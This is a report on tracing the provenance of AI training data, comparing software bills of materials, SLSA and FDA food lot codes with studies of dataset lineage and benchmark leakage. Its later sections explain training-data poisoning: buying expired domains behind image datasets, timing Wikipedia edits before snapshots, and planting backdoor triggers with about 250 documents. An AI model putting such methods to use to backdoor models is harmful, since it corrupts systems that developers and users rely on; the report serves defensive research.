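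SLSA would have made the xz-utils attack harder. The script that unpacked the hidden code was in the published release but not in the public source code, so a service that built only from the public source would have left it out. But the attacker, Jia Tan, could have added the script to the public source as well. Other programmers would have had a better chance of spotting it there, but if they had missed it, the malicious build would still have had signed, correct provenance. The top level of SLSA's newer rules for source code requires a second trusted person to review each change. That would have been hard for xz-utils to meet, because the project was run by one overstretched volunteer and Jia Tan.

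If the retired engineer planted the nonsense word in his own kettle page, he would be in Jia Tan's position, because every later signature would be genuine. Applying SLSA to training data would also take more than signing each file. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that neither SLSA nor in-toto, a related framework, can represent the lineage of AI systems, in which one model or dataset may have many parents from different organisations.

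### Accuracy and cost

A list can be wrong even when the supplier is honest. NTIA noted that a list made from the source code may differ from one made from the finished program, because the build can pull in a slightly different version of a component. CISA now asks suppliers to record whether they made the list before, during or after the build. NTIA also asked recipients to tolerate occasional honest mistakes, but the new guidance drops most of that allowance on the grounds that recipients can now expect accurate data.

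Longer lists also bring more false alarms. An earlier study that Przymus and colleagues describe found that 57% of transitive dependencies in a large sample of Java programs were unnecessary, compared with 2% of direct ones. A flaw in code that a program never runs may be harmless, but someone has to check whether it is. *Decoding Dependency Risks* (2025) examined the latest releases of 635,003 Java packages and found that only 35% were free of known flaws in their direct dependencies and the next three levels. A buyer who rejected the rest would have trouble building software. Suppliers can publish notices explaining that a particular flaw doesn't affect their product, which saves each customer from repeating the analysis.

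Good figures on the cost of producing SBOMs are hard to find. Tools generate the lists automatically, so most of the cost probably comes from chasing suppliers for missing information and investigating alarms. A list might have saved some of the 33,000 hours that one department spent on Log4Shell, but only part of that time went on finding Log4j, and the department would have had to install the patches anyway.

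### No database of bad datasets

An SBOM is useful largely because a company can automatically check it every night against a database of known flaws. When someone reports a flaw in a component, the flaw usually gets a public identifier and a database entry that names the affected versions.

Datasets have almost nothing like this. A developer with a complete record back to the hobby website could look up every source on it and learn very little. Researchers do sometimes publish problems with particular datasets. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples used to train many image generators. Developers with good lineage records could have acted on that report, but Cesarano and Monperrus write that nobody could list all the generators derived from the dataset. Log4j's maintainers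 likewise could not list everyone who used their software.

Training data is also harder to recognise than software. A copy of Log4j five levels down usually still has recognisable code and a version number, so a scanner may find it even if the supplier forgot to list it. The kettle page has no version number, loses its menus at tier 3, and may lose all its original wording if a model rewrites it. An SBOM might not mention the training data at all, because suppliers can leave out files that aren't code and CISA defers to separate G7 guidance for any extra AI fields.

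A public database of bad datasets would still help with contamination and with poison that someone had already found, but it would do little against a new attack. A search for known flaws in xz-utils 5.6.1 would not have found the backdoor before Freund published his message.

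## Food: one step back, one step forward, and a lot code that travels

Food regulators do most of their tracing after people have fallen ill. They ask patients what they ate and where, then follow purchase records back from the restaurants and shops until they find a common supplier. For most foods, the law requires a firm to record only its direct supplier and customer, so investigators have to link records firm by firm to reach the farm. In 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a rule that would keep a lot code with certain foods from the first packing to the restaurant, but firms don't have to follow it yet.

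### Joining the records after an alarm

A 2002 US law introduced the one-step duty for most firms that make, pack, ship, store or import food. The Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration's Food Traceability Rule* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, notes that the law left out farms and restaurants, the two ends of most supply chains. The EU's General Food Law, also from 2002, has a similar rule that includes farms.

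Neither law requires a firm to know its supplier's suppliers. A packer shows its purchase records to investigators, and its customers don't have to see them. This avoids much of the secrecy problem with smelters. But a trace can go many tiers deep only if every firm along the way kept usable records.

The briefing works through a simplified outbreak in which people fall ill after eating food from two restaurants and a grocery shop. Fifteen firms supply the three outlets. Restaurant C bought from two distributors, so its food arrived by two routes:

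| Tier, counted back from Restaurant C | First route | Second route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distributor E | Distributor F |
| 2 | Grower/Packer C | Repacker B |
| 3 | – | Packer B |
| 4 | – | Grower D |

Investigators following the second route need records from four firms in turn to identify one farm. They then do the same for the other restaurant and the shop. Those routes also lead to Grower/Packer C, so it is the only supplier that all three outlets share and the likely source.

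Suppose Distributor E has lost its records. Restaurant C can still name the distributor, but the distributor can't say where the food came from. The only complete route from Restaurant C ends at Grower D, which had nothing to do with the outbreak, so the three outlets no longer seem to share a farm. Investigators might get round the gap, because the seller should have recorded each sale too. If they already suspected Grower/Packer C, they could ask whether it had sold to Distributor E; otherwise, they would have to ask every grower that might have.

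A repacker that fills its boxes from three packers' crates may have complete records of its suppliers and still not know whose cucumbers went into which box. EU law does not expressly require it to record that.

The FDA hired the Institute of Food Technologists to run practice traces on tomatoes and on processed foods containing chicken, peanuts or red pepper. It concluded that one-step records were not always enough to connect shops and restaurants to a common supplier. The firms lacked a shared vocabulary and a standard set of records. National Law Review's *From Farm to Fork* (2026) describes the same difficulty in past romaine lettuce outbreaks, which often took weeks to narrow down. The firms mostly had records, but investigators struggled to link them.

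### The traceability lot code

The Food Traceability Rule is the FDA's attempt to make those links in advance. It covers higher-risk foods, including leafy greens, cucumbers, melons, soft cheeses, eggs, nut butters and many kinds of seafood. The agency chose them with a scoring model whose factors include past outbreaks, the severity of illness and how easily germs grow on the food.

FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* requires firms to make records at seven kinds of event: harvesting, cooling, first packing, the landing of fish, shipping, receiving, and "transformation", which covers processing, mixing, repacking and relabelling. The records vary by event but include dates, places and quantities. Growers must also keep a map with the coordinates of each field.

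Whoever first packs the food gives the batch a traceability lot code, and every later record must include it. Firms that only ship or store the food may not replace the code. A firm that transforms the food assigns a new code and keeps records linking it to the old one. Each firm also passes on the location of whoever assigned the code, or a reference to that location, such as a web address.

In the example, an investigator could take the code from Restaurant C's delivery records and go straight to Grower/Packer C, without waiting for Distributor E. On the second route, the code would lead to Repacker B, which assigned a new code when it repacked the food. Repacker B's records should then lead to Packer B, and Packer B's to the farm. The code lets investigators skip firms that only handle the food, but they still need records from every firm that mixes or changes it.

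Firms must give the FDA their records within 24 hours of a request, or by a later time the agency accepts. In an outbreak, most firms must also supply a sortable spreadsheet.

The rule exempts many small producers. The FDA estimated that 63% of produce farms would be exempt but that they account for only 1% of the relevant sales. It estimated that 98% of egg producers would be exempt, also accounting for 1% of sales. This exemption makes sense for food because a farm with few sales can make only a limited number of people ill, but it would work poorly for training data, where a very small website can supply enough poisoned pages to matter. The rule also exempts food that undergoes a kill step to reduce germs, provided the firm documents the step.

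### Why firms said they could not comply

The FDA originally set a deadline of 20 January 2026, but very few firms expected to meet it. FDA's *Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* (2025), which proposed a 30-month delay, lists their reasons. Many supply chains did not routinely keep or share some of the required details, and firms' computer systems often could not exchange them. Shops and distributors worried about the volume of data. Distributors were also struggling to get lot codes from suppliers and to pass them on cheaply.

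Even well-prepared firms depended on others to pass on the lot code. If one firm fails to do so, the code never reaches the shop or restaurant, where the FDA usually has to start tracing. The agency therefore rejected a phased introduction. A software bill of materials with one gap can still help a buyer find the other components, but a lot code that stops at the distributor is of little use to someone starting from the restaurant.

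The FDA's argument is weaker where one large buyer can make its suppliers take part. Kroger, Albertsons and Walmart had built the rule's requirements into their tracing programmes before the agency announced the delay, according to a consumer coalition's letter described in Food Safety Magazine's *Congress Urged to Prevent FDA Traceability Rule Delay* (2026). A big AI developer might similarly be able to demand codes from its paid vendors.

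The FDA was late too. It has been developing its own system to receive and analyse the records since 2022, and now expects to finish it by July 2028.

The benefits are hard to value in dollars. The FDA estimated that the 30-month delay would save firms about $775 million and lose about $1.2 billion in benefits, counted over 20 years with a 7% discount rate. But the savings could range from $56 million to $3.3 billion and the lost benefits from $90 million to $3.4 billion, so the delay could produce either a net loss or a net gain. These figures cover only the delay, not the full rule, which would apply to nearly 485,000 establishments, about nine in ten of them shops and restaurants.

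In November 2025 Congress barred the FDA from spending money to enforce the rule before 20 July 2028, the date the agency had proposed. In the same law, Congress told the agency to look for "additional flexibilities" in how firms track individual lots. Marler (2026), in *Publisher's Platform*, objects that the lot code is the only part of the rule that shortens a trace, so relaxing that requirement would leave firms with the paperwork and little of the benefit. Marler is a lawyer who represents outbreak victims, but the FDA also treats the code as central in its own guidance.

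The rule may still change before anyone has to follow it. Beach (2026) reports in *FDA meeting seeks to gather input on exemptions from Food Traceability Rule* that FDA proposed exempting some cottage cheese early in 2026 and had drafted guidance to reduce some firms' duties by October. The current funding runs out on 11 December 2026, and the next funding bill could keep the bar on enforcement, change it or drop it.

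### Lettuce, 2026: two weeks waiting for records

Leafy greens are on the FDA's list, so the largest *Cyclospora* outbreak in US history gives some idea of what the rule might have changed. *Cyclospora* is a parasite that causes severe diarrhoea. Food Safety Magazine reports that Michigan usually has 40 to 50 cases a year but identified 58 in the last full week of June 2026 and opened an investigation.

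The first clues came from interviews. Michigan investigators questioned 3,114 patients, and about 70% had eaten food from Taco Bell. The state then checked each ingredient in the meals of 190 of the chain's customers and found that 90% had eaten iceberg lettuce.

FDA next used records to trace lettuce back from restaurants where patients had eaten, according to its *Investigation of Multistate Outbreak of Cyclospora Illnesses* (2026). By 16 July the routes had converged on one supplier, Taylor Farms de Mexico, which began a recall the next day. CIDRAP's opinion article *The Cyclospora outbreak was, and still is, a communications failure* says the trace went on to a single independent farm in central Mexico.

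Product testing contributed little at that stage. On 18 July the FDA reported that lettuce sampled at the border had tested positive, but a day later it withdrew the result as a false positive, which left it with no confirmed positive sample. It stood by the recall because of the interviews and purchase records, and CDC's *Investigation Update* (2026) bases its conclusion on the same kinds of evidence.

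The trace could probably have started sooner. According to Gritton (2026), a trade-press summary of documents obtained by Bloomberg News, Michigan officials spoke to Taco Bell's owner, Yum Brands, on 2 July and asked to talk to its supply chain team. Consumer Federation of America (2026), which campaigns for the rule, says Taco Bell took nearly two weeks to hand over records that the rule would have required within 24 hours. Meanwhile, the supplier was still shipping lettuce that it later recalled. The FDA has confirmed deliveries between 29 June and 16 July.

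The delay was in handing over records, so a lot code alone would not have fixed it. Marler says codes were "likely" also missing between the packer and the restaurants, but the FDA does not blame records for any delay in its account. The 24-hour deadline applies to requests from the FDA, and the first requests here came from state officials, who would have needed the FDA to step in early for the deadline to apply.

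Records also helped contain the outbreak. They showed that recalled lettuce had gone to 31 states, and that buyers might have sent it on to eight more places. By September the FDA had counted 12,883 laboratory-confirmed illnesses and two deaths. Most patients had fallen ill before the recall.

### Applesauce, 2023: lead at the second tier

*Cyclospora* got into the lettuce by accident. Somebody probably added the lead in the applesauce case for profit, which makes that case closer to data poisoning.

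In the autumn of 2023, health officials in North Carolina investigated four children whose blood tests showed high levels of lead. They identified WanaBana apple and cinnamon puree pouches as a likely shared source. The state tested several lots and found extremely high concentrations of lead. At the end of October, the FDA warned parents not to buy the pouches or feed them to children, and the company recalled them.

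Records then led investigators to Ecuador, where Austrofood made the puree. Austrofood bought ground cinnamon from Negasmart, and another business had ground it from sticks grown in Sri Lanka. Counting back from Austrofood, Negasmart was at tier 1 and the grinder at tier 2.

Investigators used the records to identify places to test. Cinnamon that the FDA sampled at Austrofood contained up to 5,110 parts per million of lead, about 2,000 times a limit that an international food standards body was considering. Ecuadorian officials tested unground cinnamon sticks and found no such contamination, so somebody had probably added the lead during or after grinding. The cinnamon also contained chromium, which suggested lead chromate, a yellow pigment that dishonest sellers use to brighten spices. In February 2024 the Ecuadorian authorities named the grinder as the likely source.

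The FDA could stop the puree at the US border and inspect Austrofood, which exported to the United States. It had little authority over the two businesses further back because they did not ship there themselves, so it relied on Ecuador's regulator for those tiers. US health officials eventually counted more than 500 confirmed, probable or suspected cases.

Blood tests revealed the problem, and tests on the pouches confirmed it. Better records would not have raised the alarm, because every invoice could have correctly described the product as ground cinnamon, with the right weight, date and seller. The Food Traceability Rule would not have helped much either, because spices are not on its list. Records mattered after the discovery, when investigators needed to know which businesses to visit and which pouches to remove.

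Detection can also fail without usable records. The FDA has investigated more than 50 outbreaks since 2024, and nobody has identified the contaminated food in at least ten of them.

For training data, the equivalent of a sick patient is a model that behaves badly. If the kettle pages make chatbots recommend one brand, users may notice and complain. A backdoor may cause no noticeable symptoms, whereas lead at least shows up in a routine blood test. Developers can test models too, but until a test or a user finds the fault, they have nothing to trace, even with perfect lot codes.

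### A lot code for the kettle page

Under the FDA's scheme, a firm that receives food without a lot code from an exempt supplier must assign one, unless the firm is a shop or restaurant. A similar rule would suit training data well. The crawl archive at tier 4 could assign the code when it copied the page, so the retired engineer and the hobby website would not have to do anything.

The archive would first have to decide what counts as a lot. A food lot usually contains items grown or packed under similar conditions, so one bad cucumber is a reason to suspect the rest of the box. An entire crawl would be a poor lot, since one doctored kettle page gives almost no reason to suspect a billion pages from other sites. One website's pages from one collection date would be more useful. A developer who found the doctored page could then check the site's other pages without throwing away the crawl.

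The code would next have to survive filtering at tier 3. It has to be a label stored beside the page rather than a hash of the text, because the corpus publisher strips out menus and adverts, which changes the hash. Every program that cleans the page has to copy the label across. If two websites carry the same kettle page and the publisher removes the duplicate, it should keep both codes, because the developer may later need to know that both sites carried the page.

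Mixing should be less of a problem than with ore or food, because pages stay separate in a file. But if the university group publishes its home-repair dataset without the codes, the vendor has nothing to forward. The vendor might recover some codes by searching for the same text in the original corpus, but that won't work for pages the group edited heavily.

Rewriting is the hardest case for lot codes. Under the food rule, a model that turned the kettle page into a question and answer would be transforming it, so the result would need a new code linked to both the original page and the model. The link to the page is useful. The link to the model leads to everything in its training data, perhaps billions of pages, any of which might have influenced the wording. That is too many to narrow the search, but the link would still identify the model, and a developer could then find and remove everything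 the model had written.

Finally, the code would have to last much longer than it does on food. Congress barred the FDA from making firms keep these records for more than two years, and told it to take the food's shelf life into account. By the time the lettuce outbreak ended, the last best-by dates had passed and probably nobody still had any of the recalled lettuce. A dataset doesn't expire, so someone can download the home-repair collection years after the university group has disbanded, and the doctored page will be as harmful as ever.

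## Open training datasets: how long the chains are and what they pass on

Open datasets have no lot codes, so anyone tracing one must rely on what its publishers wrote about it. In 2026, researchers traced some of the most popular datasets this way. The deepest had nine levels of ancestors, and some contained test questions that their makers had included unknowingly.

These are post-training datasets. A developer first trains a model on a huge amount of web text, then post-trains it on smaller, selected sets of questions and answers so that it follows instructions and solves problems. Most open post-training datasets are on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets.

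### How software agents traced 83 datasets

Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, started from 83 widely used text datasets in four domains: general, mathematics, code and science. The information they needed was scattered across web pages, papers and blog posts, so they used agents (language models that carry out a task in steps) to read it all.

One agent read a dataset's Hugging Face page and looked for links to papers, code and blog posts. Other agents fetched those documents. A third group identified the datasets used to build it, leaving out any mentioned only as a test or comparison. For each source, they recorded how the new dataset used it, a confidence level, and the passage that supported the connection. The system then repeated the process for each source, and for the sources of those sources.

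It stopped at root datasets, which have no recorded upstream dataset, and it did not trace the sources of anything released before 2020. A root dataset may be original work, or its publisher may not have said where the data came from.

Because language models sometimes invent things, another agent checked the links. It matched informal names to Hugging Face entries, deleted links in which the source was newer than the dataset supposedly made from it, and dropped low-confidence claims without evidence. People reviewed other doubtful links. These checks would miss a wrong link that an agent had rated high-confidence. The type of link is less certain than its existence, because some publishers wrote only that a dataset was "based on" another, and the agent had to guess how they had used it.

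The result was a graph of 430 datasets with 971 links between them. Of the 430, 212 are roots.

### What the average depth hides

| Domain | Datasets | Average depth | Roots | Average depth without roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 285 | 1.05 | 68% | 3.3 |
| Code | 98 | 2.12 | 44% | 3.8 |
| Science | 44 | 2.82 | 48% | 5.4 |
| Mathematics | 99 | 2.92 | 38% | 4.7 |

Depth here means the number of levels of derivation. The dataset counts add up to more than 430 because some datasets cover several domains. The last column is calculated from the other figures, assuming that a root counts as zero in the average.

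General datasets look shallow mainly because so many of them are roots, meaning they have no recorded sources. A few very large collections account for much of this. FineWeb alone has 111 recorded sources, and three other general collections have between 54 and 79 each. Together, these four datasets make up 314 of the 971 links, nearly a third. Each root pulls the average depth towards zero, although a developer is more likely to download the finished collection than one of its sources.

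An earlier study by the same laboratory, *OpenDataArena* (2025), found much deeper chains. It started from 70 datasets that had produced good models and reached 411 datasets with 941 links, almost the same size as the later study's graph. The average depth was 4.83 for general data and 5.18 for mathematics, with a maximum of 11. Chains are unlikely to have shrunk that much in four months. The earlier study probably averaged over its starting datasets, while the later one averaged over every dataset it found. The earlier figures are closer to what a developer would face.

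Averages also don't measure how many sources a dataset draws on. AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, a popular dataset for mathematics and code, has 19 direct sources. *OpenDataArena* counted 435 after tracing each of those back. That count must include repeats, because the paper's whole graph has only 411 datasets.

The dataset open-instruct-v1 includes another dataset, self_instruct, both directly and through a third dataset. Li and colleagues measured a redundancy rate of 46% in open-instruct-v1, counting only exact copies. A poisoned example in the repeated part could reach the model twice.

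### Omni-MATH in Caco: a source at tier 3

Omni-MATH is a benchmark, a set of questions for comparing models, made up of olympiad-level mathematics problems. Li and colleagues searched for its 4,406 questions in training datasets and found many of them in Caco-1.3M, a collection of 1.3 million problems with worked solutions. For a developer who trains on Caco, the chain looks like this:

| Tier | Dataset | Omni-MATH questions in it |
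|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caco-1.3M | 1,672 (37.95%) |
| 2 | DeepScaleR | 3,502 (79.48%) |
| 2 | Big-Math | 2,554 (57.97%) |
| 3 | Omni-MATH | 4,406 (100%) |

The percentages are shares of the benchmark. The 1,672 questions make up about 0.13% of Caco, so someone reading a random sample would probably not notice them.

A tier-1 disclosure would show that the developer used Caco. A tier-2 disclosure would add Caco's own sources, which were already public. *Scaling Code-Assisted Chain-of-Thoughts and Instructions for Model Reasoning* (Lin, Pei and colleagues, 2025) lists the MATH dataset, DeepScaleR, Big-Math and a set of programming problems called KodCode. It does not list Omni-MATH, so a reader would have to look up DeepScaleR or Big-Math to find it, or have a record that reached tier 3.

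The agents worked from published documents, so the necessary information was already public. As with food, each publisher had recorded the previous step, and somebody had to join the records. Seven of the eight people who wrote the Caco paper also co-wrote *Tracing the Roots*, so Caco's makers later helped to find the test questions in their own dataset. This overlap makes it very likely that the questions were included by accident. It also suggests that even researchers who study training data for a living may not look past their direct suppliers when they build a dataset.

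The Caco paper's main tests did not include Omni-MATH, so this leak didn't inflate those scores. But it could inflate the scores of any model later trained on Caco and tested on Omni-MATH.

A developer could have found the leak without lineage records by searching Caco for the benchmark's questions, as Li and colleagues did to measure it. But they counted only exact matches. Caco's makers had a model turn solutions into code and then write new problems from that code, so the search may have missed reworded versions of the same questions. People outside the company usually can't search the training data, so they have to detect contamination from the finished model. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) examined three leading ways to do this and concluded that they cannot yet fully replace open provenance records.

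### What gets lost on the way

Some routes are longer. One chain runs from TheoremQA, a benchmark of 799 questions that involve applying theorems, through five other datasets to OmniThought-0528, which a team at Alibaba published. The same team made the last of those five. This route has six hand-offs, which puts TheoremQA at tier 6. A shorter route runs through two outside datasets, MathInstruct and OpenThoughts2-1M, and puts TheoremQA at tier 3. TheoremQA's publisher also made MathInstruct. A three-tier record would therefore find TheoremQA but miss the longer route by which its questions could also have arrived.

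Along the shorter route, the number of leaked questions fell from 535 in MathInstruct to 71 in OpenThoughts2-1M and 35 in OmniThought-0528. Those 35 questions could raise a model's TheoremQA score by at most four percentage points, but the same number of poisoned documents could be a more serious problem.

A link in the graph shows that material could have passed from one dataset to another, but confirming that it did requires counting the questions. For example, LIMO draws on DeepScaleR but is not on Li and colleagues' list of datasets with measured leaks. LIMO's makers may have happened to pick problems other than the leaked ones.

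What survives also depends on how people reuse a dataset. A common method is to keep each question and have a stronger model write a new, longer answer. Any test questions in the dataset stay unchanged. If someone had planted a nonsense word in a question and a rhyme in its answer, the word would probably survive but the rhyme would be replaced, unless the stronger model had also learned to answer that word with a rhyme.

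### Twenty sources for 1.45 million problems

A newer study, *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), compares the data itself, so it can find links that nobody documented. It covers datasets for training in which a model attempts problems and software checks its final answers. The researchers hashed every question and looked for the same hash in older datasets. For questions without an exact match, they used a language model to find others with a similar meaning and checked the matches by hand. If more than 1% of the questions were still unexplained, they looked for a missing source, added it and started again.

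Over 99.7% of 1.45 million problems were traced to 20 original sources, such as school exercises, olympiad collections and a mathematics forum. The five largest sources supplied 70% of the problems. Some later datasets had reused older material without crediting it, so an agent could not have discovered the reuse by reading the documentation.

The study also found 36,148 items that closely matched questions in 14 mathematics benchmarks. Some of these leaks would not appear even in a perfect record of a dataset's ancestors. DeepMath-103K, published in April 2025, contains a near-copy of a question from BeyondAIME, a benchmark published that June. Huang and colleagues traced the training copy to Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Because BeyondAIME came out later, it can't be an ancestor of DeepMath-103K at any tier. The benchmark's question probably came from Stack Exchange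 or a similar source.

Content matching also has limits. It took a lot of manual work for one subject, older papers and files are disappearing, and a heavily rewritten problem may no longer resemble its source closely enough to match.

Checking the twenty sources would cover most of the original mathematics problems, so these sources could serve as a control point, as smelters do for minerals. But a forum counts as one source and has thousands of contributors, so somebody would still have to check the individual posts.

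Other kinds of data are less concentrated. In Li and colleagues' graph, the most reused dataset, MATH, feeds 19 others directly, while the most reused general dataset feeds only seven. About 195 of the 285 general datasets are roots, so checking a few popular datasets would leave most of the original material unchecked.

### Model families: 40 levels deep, with 161 main roots

People often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on new data, so models have lineages too. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) identified the models that 3,859 Hugging Face applications used, then followed fine-tuning links in both directions until they had 109,211 models.

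Most chains had no more than two levels of fine-tuning. The deepest, in the family of Cohere's Command R model, had 40. Some of those levels may be successive versions by the same person, which would add no tiers.

Some of the families are deep, but they have few roots. Ma and colleagues traced 98,436 of the models, or 90.1%, to 161 roots. Their collection method exaggerates this concentration somewhat, because following links from popular models is bound to turn up large families. Even so, checking 161 roots would be much easier than checking 98,436 models.

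As with smelters, a check on the root would cover something every descendant inherited, because fine-tuning starts from a model's existing weights. But the check doesn't cover new data used in later fine-tuning, so a chain of 40 levels with a clean root still has dozens of points where someone could add poison.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied 16,977 models that a security database had flagged, mostly for problems such as files that can run harmful code. They found only 419 models fine-tuned from these. One flagged model had 24 such descendants, some of which had inherited its unsafe file format. The study is about files and program code, so it can't show how often poison in training data would pass to a descendant. The researchers also found no sign, in the code they analysed, that developers verified where a model came from.

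### What nobody wrote down

Ma and colleagues also tried to trace datasets, with much less success. Only 308 of the 3,859 applications named their datasets directly. The researchers used a language model to read model descriptions, checked its answers by hand, and identified 2,406 datasets. They found just 68 cases in which one dataset came from another, and none of those chains went back any further.

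Li and colleagues found 971 links among far fewer datasets. They chose popular datasets, which tend to have papers, and read those papers along with everything else they could find. Ma and colleagues relied largely on descriptions that users had written. A measured depth of two can therefore mean that the chain is short or that its description is incomplete, and it is impossible to tell which from the figures alone.

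Other studies of Hugging Face found similar gaps:

- Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, followed the recorded sources of 3,988 models and reached only 708 datasets.
- Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, examined 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the entries for licence and method of reuse were blank.
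- Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found that a model's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's.

The last finding makes tracing harder, because a developer starts with the newest model in a family, which tends to have the least documentation.

Ajibode and colleagues trained a program to guess missing entries using the settings file that comes with most models, since different kinds of reuse change the settings in different ways. This raised the number of chains with a method listed at every step from 31,795 to 131,788, but the added methods are predictions. Knowing that someone fine-tuned a model also does not show what data they used.

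### Why test questions are a poor guide to hidden attacks

The Omni-MATH questions passed through two or more publishers without anyone downstream noticing, but this doesn't show that a backdoor would do the same.

Test questions are unusually likely to be copied from one dataset to the next, because they are clear, difficult and have correct answers, so dataset makers want to keep them. Poisoned examples might not last as long. Caco's makers discarded any problem whose written answer differed from the output of its code. This check would catch many planted wrong answers, but it would do little about an example with a correct answer and a hidden trigger.

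Test questions are also easy to find, because anyone can download the benchmark and search for them, but nobody outside the attack has a list of the poisoned documents. Of the 18 dataset problems that Ma and colleagues confirmed from user reports, none was deliberate poisoning. Most were files that would not load properly, or noisy and mislabelled data. Users report only what they can see, so these reports are weak evidence of how common hidden attacks are.

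The biggest difference from poisoning is that the makers of DeepScaleR and Big-Math had no reason to hide their use of Omni-MATH. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot recover a source that someone omits or conceals, and a person planting poison would presumably hide the source. Once poison is found, their graph could still show which datasets draw on the poisoned one. But the graph stops at root datasets, many of which contain text from websites that anyone can edit.

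## Web crawls: when the poison enters at the last tier

Most large open collections of web text come from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a non-profit copies at regular intervals. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplied every document in FineWeb and 97% of those in Dolma 3, two of these collections. A developer who discloses "Common Crawl" has therefore named the source of nearly all this text without identifying who wrote it.

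In the kettle example, that disclosure stops at tier 4. The hobby website is at tier 5 and the retired engineer at tier 6. Anyone who can change a web page can add poison there, and doing so can cost very little. 250 documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor, but it is less clear whether so few could plant a dangerous one that still works in a finished chatbot.

### Web addresses that change hands

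Before 2023, researchers had published hundreds of papers on data poisoning, but many assumed that an attacker could get poisoned data into the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023).

The study covered mainly image datasets. Images take up a lot of space and raise copyright and privacy problems, so publishers often release only a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images from the original websites. LAION-400M, for instance, lists about 400 million addresses. The image at an address can change after the publisher makes the list, so someone who downloads the dataset two years later may get a different picture from the one the publisher saw.

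An attacker can exploit this gap by buying expired domains. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put new content at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset they studied for about $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images.

Older datasets were more exposed. In a 2010 collection of celebrity faces, 6.5% of the images were on expired domains, compared with 0.3% in the largest LAION collection from 2022. But even on the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for less than $1,000, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had expired in the meantime.

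To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each one and recorded the requests, replying with an error message instead of an image. They counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They also tested the effect of poisoning on a private copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten chosen pictures, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and the model they trained on it mislabelled six of the ten.

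They looked for signs that somebody had already done this to two of the datasets and found none.

Wikipedia has a different weakness. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train on complete copies of the encyclopedia, which Wikipedia releases twice a month. A bad edit that is still live when an article is copied stays in that copy permanently. The copying followed a predictable schedule, so an attacker could edit articles just before they were copied. Using 18 months of edit history, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get bad edits into 6.5% of English articles, though they expected bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attack below that.

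Of the 35 non-English Wikipedia editions examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. Models for those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

### Content hashes and the data they discard

Carlini and colleagues proposed that publishers record a hash of each image when they build the list, so that downloading software can discard any that have changed. They contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six now come with hashes. They also added an optional check to the most popular downloading tool.

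Checking hashes discards a lot of harmless data. One dataset from 2018 listed 3.3 million images, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hash. Resizing an image or saving it in another format changes its hash. A user who required a match would lose two-thirds of the dataset, almost all of it for innocent reasons. According to Carlini and colleagues, the makers of LAION-400M kept the hashes optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Three datasets released after the first version of their paper had no hashes.

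The paper's reviewers objected that the attack worked only on datasets that lacked standard precautions. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked them.

For Wikipedia, they suggested copying the articles in random order, or holding each copy back while trusted editors undid bad edits. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the problem, but the paper reports no change to the copying process.

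These fixes are much less useful for Common Crawl. It stores the text of each page, so developers can use hashes to confirm that their copy matches the archive's. But they have no earlier, trusted version of the web to compare the archive with, and no group of editors checks billions of pages.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Earlier studies usually measured poison as a percentage of the training data, with 0.1% a typical figure. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, which is a lot of text to plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of documents matters more than the percentage.

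The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models got proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per parameter. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained three models for each combination.

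Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
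|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, although the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which makes up for the dilution.

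If this holds for still larger models, the hobby website alone could supply all the poison, since 250 pages is not a large website.

The researchers also tested another behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They added it to a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, using poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

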